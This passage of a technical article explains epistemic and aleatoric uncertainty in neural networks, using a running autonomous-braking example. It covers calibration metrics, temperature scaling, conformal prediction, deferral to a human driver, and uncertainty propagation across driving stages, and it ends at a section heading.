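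The variance split also works for a yes-or-no outcome. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty in classification as the variance of the networks' probabilities, and proposes a test of whether that variance is trustworthy. For the obstacle, this variance is 0.052 out of a total of 0.124, or 42%, close to the 41% from entropy.

De Jong and colleagues describe another problem with entropy, drawing on earlier work by Wimmer and colleagues. For two classes, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot add up to more than log 2. If every network gives an unfamiliar object a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric part is already log 2, so the epistemic part must be zero, however little the networks have learned about such objects.

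### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young proves that mutual information does not fit the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. The proof formalizes the example of the hidden binary fact. Each input is 0 or 1, and a fair coin $J$ has already been flipped, but the result is hidden. Every training example has input 0, and its label is its own coin flip, independent of $J$. At input 1, the label equals $J$.

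A model that has to predict the label at input 1 has a total uncertainty of log 2. Anyone who knew $J$ would have none, so all of it counts as mutual information. It stays at log 2 until someone adds a labelled example at input 1. Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as mutual information must therefore accept that training data may never reduce it. Someone who defines it as whatever more training data removes must call this uncertainty aleatoric, although a single observation eliminates it. Young proposes three categories instead of two:

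| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Possible case for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, under the given model | Glare that hides the road from the camera |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | A rare type of junction, with recordings from summer driving |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Snow, with recordings from summer driving only |

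Young also works out what happens near the extreme case of a training set with no snow. Suppose the label at input 1 equals $J$ only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then log 2 minus the entropy of a 10% chance, or 0.368 nats. Observations at input 1 reduce it quickly, to at most $0.6^k$ after $k$ observations, which is 0.006 after ten. But if only one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples. More data of the same kind will now settle the question in theory, but a project with a limited budget may see almost no benefit.

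More data can even increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Young shows this with two candidate models that agree wherever there are training data but differ at the point of interest. More data make each candidate's prediction there more precise without showing which candidate is right, so the predictions become easier to tell apart. In simulations, the mutual information rose slightly at every step, from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32.

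### What ensemble disagreement measures

Practitioners rarely have exact posterior samples to compute mutual information from, so many train a deep ensemble and use the disagreement among its members as an estimate. Young proves two theorems about when this estimate fails.

One theorem covers ensembles of predictors that are trained across many small tasks and take a task's data as input. With enough training, every member approaches the prediction with the lowest expected loss, which is the average over all the possibilities. In the noisy problem above, some networks sampled faithfully from the posterior would predict 0.1 and others 0.9. Fully trained networks all predict 0.5 instead, so their disagreement vanishes. In experiments with ensembles of eight small networks, the estimate of ignorance based on this disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000,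 while the true value stayed at 0.368.

The other theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where many weight settings fit the data perfectly. If each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, gradient descent leaves an ensemble variance of

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x^*\rVert^2$$

where $P_N x^*$ is the part of the new input that lies in directions the training data never touch. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the true posterior variance has the same form, with $\tau$ in place of $\alpha$. The ensemble's figure is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Doubling the scale of the starting weights, which is a setting of the optimiser, quadruples the stated uncertainty. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, simulated ensembles matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

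Neither theorem describes an image classifier trained on one dataset. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two cases but does not prove it, and the second theorem shows that an ensemble gets the variance right when $\alpha$ equals $\tau$. The comparison with HMC in the previous section, where ensembles did well, does not show whether their variance is right, because Izmailov and colleagues compared averaged predictions. An ensemble can have the right average while its members disagree too much or too little.

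### Uncertain weights, settled function

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks whose weights stay uncertain even after the data have determined the function. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their weights does not change the output. Five units can therefore appear in 120 orders, and the posterior gives every order equal probability, however much data arrives.

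A network with more units than the function needs can also split one unit's output among several. Suppose one unit with incoming weights $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ would be enough, but the network has several. Each copy $m$ can take the weights $\sqrt{c_m}\,w_1$ and $\sqrt{c_m}\,w_2$, with nonnegative shares $c_m$ that add up to one. The hidden units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so each copy contributes $c_m$ times the original output. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, so a Gaussian prior does not favour one division over another, and the shares remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

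Rügamer tested this on data from a network with five hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 training examples. With a model of the right size, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as the data grew, while the predictions converged to the true function. The variance vanished when he considered only one ordering of the units. In wider networks, the sampled shares closely followed the distribution he had derived.

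These symmetries would help explain why the HMC chains of Izmailov and colleagues mostly agreed in their predictions but not in their individual weights. They also show that the spread of the weights is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information and output variance avoid this problem because they depend on the weights only through the predictions. The problem remains for any method that works on the weights directly. Rügamer, for example, reports distorted estimates of which weights matter when a network learns tasks one after another.

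### Can the two estimates be told apart?

Before these proofs, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) had found that, in practice, the two estimates interact during learning and the aleatoric estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the entropy split on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used twelve methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. For each method, they ranked the images once by estimated ignorance and once by estimated noise. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings, so the second estimate added little to the first. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images, which makes models more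 ignorant about them. They estimated that this unavoidable correlation is no more than 0.45.

Two estimates built separately worked better. One was the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, and the other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. But the test of epistemic uncertainty was to detect corrupted images, and the distance measure had an advantage because its training had included the same corruptions at the same strength. The advantage disappeared when the corruptions were stronger.

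The use of correlation as a test is disputed. de Jong and colleagues argue that accurate estimates of ignorance and noise have to be correlated if the two occur together in a dataset. They instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Varying the training set from 1% to 100% of the data should change only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling a growing share of the labels should change only the aleatoric one.

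With the entropy split, each estimate responded mostly to its own cause but also tended to respond to the other's. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose with the size of the training set when it should have stayed level. On ImageNet, with an ensemble trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate was almost uncorrelated with the effect of shuffled labels (0.015), as it should have been, but the aleatoric estimate was strongly correlated with the effect of dataset size (0.947).

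Pretraining made ignorance and noise harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained ensemble to CIFAR-10, the correlation between the epistemic estimate and label noise rose from 0.312 to 0.985. Mucsányi and colleagues had started from pretrained networks, which may account for part of their result. Many practical applications also start from a pretrained model. The experiments test the separation on average over a dataset, whereas a vehicle needs it for each image.

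*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.91 between its estimates of ignorance and noise. The correlation fell as the researchers removed the most uncertain cases, and they concluded that their models had learned to distinguish the two. This is weak evidence, because removing the cases with the highest total uncertainty removes those where both estimates are large, which tends to lower the correlation whether or not the estimates are any good.

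To check estimates against known answers, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves from known distributions over functions. They could then compute the correct posterior. Their target for epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss one should expect from the model's actual prediction, given all the functions that remain plausible. For squared error this is

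$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[f(x^*)]}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}}+\underbrace{(\bar f(x^*)-\hat y)^2}_{\text{error of the prediction}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the correct posterior and $\hat y$ is what the model predicts. The two-weight network shows why the second term matters. At $x=2$ the constant solution gives 1 and the V-shaped solution gives 0, so the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. A Gaussian centred on the constant solution predicts 1, which adds a squared error of another 0.25. The total is 0.5, but the independent Gaussians report a variance of about 0.008.

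Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and between estimated and true noise from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method's epistemic estimate matched the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so all of them tended to miss errors in their own predictions. The two best methods combine learned features or hidden variables with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, and do not sample all of a network's weights.

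The two estimates looked less mixed here than in the ImageNet benchmark. Wizgall and colleagues found that the true noise and the true spread already had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Measured against that spread, the excess correlation was 0.08 for Monte Carlo dropout, −0.02 for the Laplace approximation, −0.07 for deep ensembles and 0.58 for the worst method, a form of boosted decision trees. These are small regression problems, though, and no equivalent test with known answers exists for large image classifiers.

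They also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty, as much of the field assumes. Models trained on white wines had to recognise red ones. The models' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking against the true values when the red wines lay far from the training data. The match disappeared when the researchers compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. The best-scoring method on such a benchmark can therefore depend on which unfamiliar inputs it includes.

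### Using the split anyway

Young expects most practitioners to reply that they don't mean the textbook definition literally, only that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data. On that reading, the split depends on the model and on which data one can collect, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had argued for engineering, and it can still guide decisions. Young answers that deployed systems do apply the definition literally. In the two-region example, a program that responds to high disagreement by collecting more data from the usual source would spend its whole budget and gain nothing.

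The objection is correct about data collection, but it doesn't rule out other uses. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately when tracking objects in video, and uses the estimates to adapt the system while it runs. The correlation between the two estimates was below 0.1 in every combination of dataset and model. The noise estimate rose with the tracking error, and the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and the largest detector. Both estimates vary with things an engineer can act on, although without known correct values to compare them with, this doesn't prove that either measures what its name suggests. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the mutual information into a contribution from each class. An engineer could use this to tell whether the networks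 disagree about a pedestrian or only about the make of a lorry.

The braking decision does not require separating ignorance from noise, since both expected costs depend only on the averaged probability. Even the collapsed ensemble in Young's experiment keeps the correct average of 0.5, and at that obstacle probability the Bayes decision is still to stop. The risk lies in systems that act on disagreement alone, for example by calling a human driver only when disagreement is high. A collapsed ensemble would show almost no disagreement in a kind of scene the training data never covered, so the system would not call the driver.

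## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

The vehicle in the braking example continues when its averaged obstacle probability is below 1/21. If that probability is lower than it should be, the vehicle can follow the right rule and still cause a collision. Engineers cannot detect this error from a single scene, because a stated probability of 0.145 is consistent with either a clear road or an obstacle. They have to compare the model's probabilities with what happens over many scenes.

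### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

Let $h(X)$ be the probability that a model assigns to an event, such as an obstacle, for the input $X$, and let $Y=1$ if the event happens. The model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(Y=1\mid h(X)=p)=p$$

If a network is well calibrated, 30% of the scenes to which it assigns a 0.3 probability of an obstacle should contain one. With several classes, researchers usually check only the most probable one, so nine in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should be right.

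A BNN is not automatically calibrated. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that its averaged predictions would in theory be calibrated if the prior were true, but in practice the prior is often unknown or wrong.

A reliability diagram shows calibration graphically. It groups predictions into bins by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the $N$ predictions:

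$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m-\text{average stated probability}_m\big|$$

Here is the calculation for an invented test on 1,000 road scenes:

| Stated probability | Scenes | Average stated | Obstacles | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 700 | 0.03 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
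| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–1 | 100 | 0.95 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.041. The model is overconfident, since its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high. Only the error in the first row affects braking. If the stated probability is close to 0.03 throughout that bin, the vehicle continues, although it should stop at the observed frequency of 0.06. In the other bins, it stops whether it uses the stated probability or the observed frequency. Correcting the last four rows could therefore halve the ECE without changing any braking decision.

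The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Hoarau shows that the ECE converges to the true calibration error as the numbers of examples and bins grow, but real test sets are finite.

### Scoring rules

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The 1,000 scenes contain 217 obstacles, so a model that gives every scene a probability of 0.217 has an ECE of zero and is useless. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The two standard rules for a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 are

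$$\text{Brier score}=(p-y)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the event has true probability $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero only at $p=q$, which proves that the rule is proper. If we treat the stated probability as constant within each bin, the model in the table has a Brier score of 0.102, while the constant prediction of 0.217 has a score of 0.170. The scores therefore reward telling scenes apart as well as getting the frequencies right.

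The Brier score and the log loss treat confident mistakes differently. If a network states a 0.01 probability of an obstacle and one appears, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. If the stated probability is 0.001, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. The log loss is the better choice if the worst failure is near-certainty that a blocked road is clear, although a few such cases can dominate the average.

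### Calibrated on average and wrong at night

Suppose a model gives 10,000 scenes the same obstacle probability, 0.04, and 400 of them contain an obstacle. The ECE is zero, but the obstacle frequency differs between driving conditions. Of the 9,900 daylight scenes, 340 contain an obstacle (3.4%), compared with 60 of the 100 scenes on wet roads at night (60%).

The vehicle continues in all 10,000 scenes, because 0.04 is below 1/21. With the earlier losses of 20 for a collision and 1 for a needless stop, the total loss in the night scenes is 1,200. Stopping in all of them would have reduced it to 40. A model that gave each group its own correct frequency would lower the Brier score only from 0.038 to 0.035, which an engineer could easily overlook in a table of results.

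Testing the night scenes separately would expose the error. But someone has to think of the group beforehand and collect enough examples of it, which is hardest for the rare situations where the test matters most.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues (2017) proposed a simple correction for overconfident networks, called temperature scaling. It divides the scores $f(x)$ that go into the softmax by one number:

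$$p_T(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)/T\big)$$

This temperature, $T$, acts on the outputs and is separate from the temperature that sharpens a cold posterior. A value of $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them further apart. The user picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss on held-out data. For an ensemble or a BNN, the user can average the predictions, then rescale the logarithms of the averaged probabilities.

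A single value of $T$ cannot correct every error. In the table of 1,000 scenes, $T=1.26$ would raise 0.03 to the observed 0.06, but it would lower 0.95 only to 0.91, and the observed frequency is 0.85. It also cannot correct the error on wet roads at night, because every scene with a stated probability of 0.04 gets the same new value, day or night.

### When the inputs change

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, but a deployed model may receive data from a different distribution. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods under this kind of shift. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings as showing that accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty both deteriorated as the shift increased, and that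 deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods.

A more accurate posterior can be a disadvantage, as Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 when they tested their HMC networks on corrupted images. This can happen even when Bayes' rule is applied exactly. Suppose a corner pixel is 0 in every training image. The first-layer weights that multiply it never affect the likelihood, so with an independent prior their posterior is the same as their prior. If sensor noise later makes the pixel nonzero, it changes each sampled network's scores by a different random amount. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk those weights towards zero, so the pixel would barely affect the single network's scores.

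The newest comparison of many approximate methods comes from Sørensen and colleagues themselves. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in electrical recordings from mice. They then tested nine methods on recordings from the same source and on five other groups of animals, which differed in genotype, laboratory or species. These are some of the results for one of their two network designs (lower is better):

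| Method | Log loss, same source | Log loss, other groups | Brier score, same source | Brier score, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.242 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.094 | 0.239 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.242 |
| VI, independent Gaussians | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.099 | 0.226 |
| Langevin sampling with mini-batches | 0.152 | 0.362 | 0.072 | 0.194 |
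| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.162 |
| Ten networks, each with a fitted Gaussian | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.066 | 0.165 |

Averaging over several separately trained networks helped most, and more on the other groups than on familiar data. But the ensemble's Brier score on the other groups was still worse than that of one ordinary network on familiar data. With the second design, the ensemble's advantage on the other groups was smaller (0.187 against 0.215). The study does not show whether a more accurate posterior is safer under shift, because it did not include HMC.

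Accuracy would have predicted these scores poorly. Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program, matched the human scorers about as well as the ensemble did on the other groups, but its log loss was 0.676, more than twice the ensemble's.

Deep ensembles can lose their calibration when the data shift. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.007 and an accuracy of 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but an ECE of 0.206 and an accuracy of 57.5% on heavily corrupted versions. If overconfidence explains nearly all of the calibration error on the corrupted images, the ensemble's average confidence there was about 78%. It was still the best calibrated of the four methods tested. These newer measurements do not support the more favourable summary of the 2019 comparison in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026),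 which says that ensembles retain their calibration across shifts.

Ensembles are not always better calibrated than a single network. On one housing dataset in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a single network had the best calibration scores on both familiar and shifted data. The other methods added epistemic uncertainty, which raised their calibration errors.

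Temperature scaling cannot correct for a shift that is absent from the held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on satellite images in which the temperature was fitted to clear images. On cloudy images, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

### No observed frequency for the right weights

All these tests check the averaged prediction. The epistemic part is harder to check separately, because a driving log records whether the road was blocked but not which weight setting was right, and for most real problems no setting is exactly right.

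*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies predictors that give each input a mean probability $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. If such a predictor is calibrated in the second-order sense, the variance can be read as epistemic uncertainty. Checking this calibration takes more than one label per input. Suppose a group of inputs all have $m=1/2$. Their true probabilities could all be 1/2, or half could be 0 and half 1. With one label per input, half the labels are positive in both cases. With two independent labels per input, the pairs agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. A hospital can ask two doctors about one scan, although that also measures differences between doctors. A road scene happens only once, so its outcome can't be sampled twice.

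Researchers therefore mostly use indirect tests. According to Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, the most common test checks whether epistemic uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. This test has the weakness that Wizgall and colleagues found with their red and white wines. How methods rank also depends on the test. On ImageNet photographs, Hofman and colleagues found that a single network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar images.

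Sørensen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts disagreement between two human scorers. Averaging over networks brought no systematic improvement. Separating out the epistemic part of the uncertainty did not consistently help either, and that part was generally less informative than the total.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau's direct test is stricter than ordinary calibration. It groups inputs by the whole distribution of the sampled networks' predictions, not just the average, and requires the observed frequency in each group to equal the average prediction. Suppose a model gives a set of scenes an averaged obstacle probability of 0.145. In half of them, the networks agree closely and obstacles are present 5% of the time. In the other half, the networks disagree strongly and obstacles are present 24% of the time. The model passes the ordinary test at 0.145 because obstacles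 are present in 14.5% of the scenes overall, but it fails Hoarau's because neither half matches that figure.

Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Let $r$ be the observed frequency in a group, $\phi$ a sampled network's prediction and $\Delta$ the average prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-\phi)^2]=(r-\Delta)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\phi]$$

Epistemic calibration requires the networks' average squared error to equal the model's reported variance. For networks A, B and C in the braking example, the variance is 0.052. If such scenes contain obstacles 30% of the time instead of 14.5%, the squared error is 0.024 + 0.052 = 0.076, and the calibration error is 0.024.

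The test can show that the average is wrong for a particular pattern of disagreement, but it cannot show that the amount of disagreement is right. The variance appears on both sides of the formula and cancels, leaving only the condition $r=\Delta$, so a single calibrated network would pass even though it has no spread.

Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the average gives. Among scenes with the same average obstacle probability, those with high disagreement would contain obstacles no more often than the rest. An engineer who calls a human driver whenever the networks disagree is therefore either using the disagreement for something other than predicting obstacles or using a model that fails this test.

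To measure the error on real data, Hoarau clusters the joint predictions of all the sampled networks and compares the two sides of the formula in each cluster. The experiments used yes-or-no tasks made from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, one for each class. On CIFAR-10, random forests (collections of decision trees) had an error of about 0.04, while Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation had errors of about 0.01 or less. These tasks were fairly simple. The test also needs a lot of data, because the number of possible clusters can grow exponentially with the number of networks. In one simulation, about 200 clusters worked well with 10,000 test examples.

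### Two corrections instead of one

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses separate constants to adjust the uncertainty due to noise in the data and the uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge. Temperature scaling of an ensemble's averaged prediction implicitly assumes that both are wrong to the same degree. But an ensemble may overestimate the first and underestimate the second, in which case any single temperature makes one of the errors worse.

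For $M$ networks with scores $f_m(x)$ and average score $\bar f(x)$, JUCAL computes

$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for the individual networks and mainly changes the aleatoric uncertainty. The constant $c_2$ scales the differences between the networks. The algorithm tries pairs of values from a grid and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on a calibration set. It uses only the networks' outputs and takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor if the ensemble is already trained.

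In the braking example, with the three networks weighted by their posterior probabilities, setting $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$ raises the averaged obstacle probability from 0.145 to 0.210. If all three networks had given 0.145, the same setting would have left the average at 0.145. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ would give 0.292 in both cases.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of 5 and 50 language models that others had fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL cut the log loss by up to 15%, and the answer sets needed to include the right class 99% of the time were up to 20% smaller. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling. After calibration, the epistemic estimate for the ensembles of 50 was lower on all six tasks when the networks had trained on the full data instead of a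 tenth of it, but the aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently.

This is the desired result, but the evidence for it is indirect. JUCAL chooses both constants to minimize the log loss of the averaged prediction, so a good score does not prove that either part is correct. The main experiments also used calibration and test data from the same source. On unfamiliar inputs, the method relies on the networks' disagreement being too small by the same factor as on the calibration set. Heiss and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary.

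### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and needs no correct posterior. It puts a range of answers around the output of any model and guarantees how often the range contains the truth. To estimate the distance to an obstacle with 95% coverage, for example, an engineer would:

1. Train a model on part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute error $|y-\hat y|$ on 99 held-out scenes.
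3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, $q$.
4. Report $\hat y\pm q$ for each new scene.

If $q$ is 2 metres and the model predicts 30, the interval is 28 to 32 metres. The proof takes one step. If the 99 held-out scenes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. In general,

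$$P\big(y^*\in C(x^*)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(x^*)$ is the reported range and $\alpha$ the permitted rate of misses. The model can be a poor one, in which case the ranges are wide.

The probability in this guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over new inputs and the choice of calibration scenes. If 95% of scenes are in daylight and the intervals for those scenes always contain the true distance, the intervals at night can miss every time and coverage is still 95%. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input from finite data without further assumptions.

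Exchangeability also fails easily. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of the same scene in the training and calibration sets. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) avoided a similar problem in jet-engine data by keeping all the measurements from each engine in the same set.

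One study compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including a BNN, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and four conformal methods, all aiming for 95% coverage. On data like the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under a moderate shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. The hardest tests used data well beyond the training data, such as concrete older than any training specimen. On these tests, neither a posterior nor a conformal guarantee reliably protected coverage, which fell to an average of between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The statistical test found no systematic difference in their rankings.

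The twelfth method was a weighted form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to calibration examples resembling the new input. When too few examples resemble it, the method returns an infinite interval, which is equivalent to giving no answer. It did this for 85% of the points in the hardest tests, which is reasonable if a human can take over. But it cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs when the inputs still resemble the calibration examples, as with a new type of engine fault.

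For braking, 95% coverage would not be enough even if exchangeability held. A conformal classifier returns a set of possible classes and may leave out the true one in 5% of all scenes, which is more than 1/21. If it returns only "clear" for half of the scenes and all its misses are among them, one in ten of those scenes has an obstacle.

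## From one uncertain prediction to a sequence of decisions

A vehicle that cannot determine whether the road is clear can hand control to a human driver instead of continuing or stopping. Engineers usually implement this with a threshold on an uncertainty score, above which the system gives no answer of its own. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction, and they measure it by its coverage, the share of inputs the system handles itself, and its risk, the error rate on those inputs.

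### When to hand over

The 1,000 invented road scenes from the calibration table show the trade-off. Suppose the system reports "obstacle" when the averaged probability is above 0.5 and "clear" otherwise. (Around 0.5, either answer is wrong about half the time.)

| Scenes handed over | Coverage | Errors on the rest | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 137 | 13.7% |
| Stated probability 0.4–0.6 | 95% | 112 | 11.8% |
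| Stated probability 0.2–0.8 | 80% | 57 | 7.1% |
| Stated probability above 0.2 | 70% | 42 | 6.0% |

In the last row, 42 errors remain, twice as many as the stated probabilities imply. All of them are missed obstacles, the more serious kind of error.

The threshold should therefore depend on the losses. In the braking example, the expected loss is $20p$ for continuing and $1-p$ for stopping. If a handover always incurs a loss of 0.5 and the driver never errs, handing over has the lowest expected loss when $p$ lies between 0.025 and 0.5. The choice between continuing and stopping is hardest at $p=1/21$, where both have an expected loss of 0.95. The entropy there is only 0.19 nats. It peaks at 0.69 nats when $p=0.5$, where stopping has the same expected loss as handing over, so a threshold on entropy would call the driver in the wrong scenes.

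Real drivers also make mistakes. A driver who overlooks 5% of obstacles adds $20\times0.05\times p=p$ to the expected loss of a handover, which shrinks the range of $p$ in which handing over has the lowest expected loss to between 0.026 and 0.25. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use "deferral" when the second decision maker's errors count too. They also warn that a lower risk does not prove that a score measures ignorance, since rejecting inherently ambiguous inputs also lowers the risk.

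### Passing doubt from one stage to the next

Driving software usually has several stages. Perception turns images into a description of the scene, prediction estimates how other road users will move, and a decision stage chooses the manoeuvre. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that each stage should pass on its uncertainty as well as its best guess. It cites the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, in which the perception stage mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning.

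Their own illustration is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path. Perception detects the car but misses its flashing indicator. Some invented numbers show what a best guess loses. Let perception give a probability of 0.3 that the indicator is flashing, and let the car turn with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.02 if it is not. A perception stage that passes on only "not flashing" leaves a collision probability of 0.02, which is below 1/21, so the vehicle continues. Passing on the full probability gives

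$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.02=0.284$$

and the vehicle stops. A 3.2% chance of a flashing indicator would already have been enough to change the decision.

Separate probabilities can still leave out how the predictions depend on each other. Suppose the car is dangerous only if it is both in the turning lane and flashing, and perception gives each of these a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, both hold with probability 0.01 and the vehicle continues. If the same tenth of the weight settings produces both answers, both hold with probability 0.1 and the vehicle should stop. Multiplying the two reported probabilities ignores this dependence, so preserving it requires another method, such as running all the stages once for each sampled weight setting.

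McAllister and colleagues want every stage to be Bayesian, partly so that engineers can train the stages together. They acknowledge that separate modules are easier to validate and test. Their crossing scenario is hypothetical. They list the accumulation of errors from approximate posteriors and wrong models as an open problem.

### When each prediction becomes the next input

A controller that plans ahead needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$:

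$$s_{t+1}=f^w(s_t,a_t)+\text{noise}$$

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To try out a policy without moving the robot, the computer feeds each predicted state back into the model, together with the action the policy gives for that state. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout. Learning a model and then using it to choose actions is called model-based reinforcement learning.

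A single best-guess network is risky here because its errors compound while its confidence stays the same. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen explain in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* that the predicted states far into a rollout may be little better than random noise. The policy optimiser still treats them as certain and gives up performance in the early steps, which the model predicts well, to improve performance in the later ones.

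With a BNN, the state after one step is a distribution, and the network has to take that distribution as its next input. No formula gives the resulting distribution exactly. Particle methods approximate the distribution with a set of sample states and pass each one through the network. Moment matching replaces the distribution after every step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

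Moment matching goes wrong when the predicted paths split into separate groups. Suppose half of the particles pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right. The matched Gaussian is centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of one metre. It gives a 16% chance of being within 0.2 metres of the obstacle, where there are no particles, and only a 10% chance of being within 0.2 metres of the right-hand path, which half of the particles follow. If a second obstacle stood on that path, moment matching would understate the danger by a factor of five.

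### Redrawing the weights or keeping them

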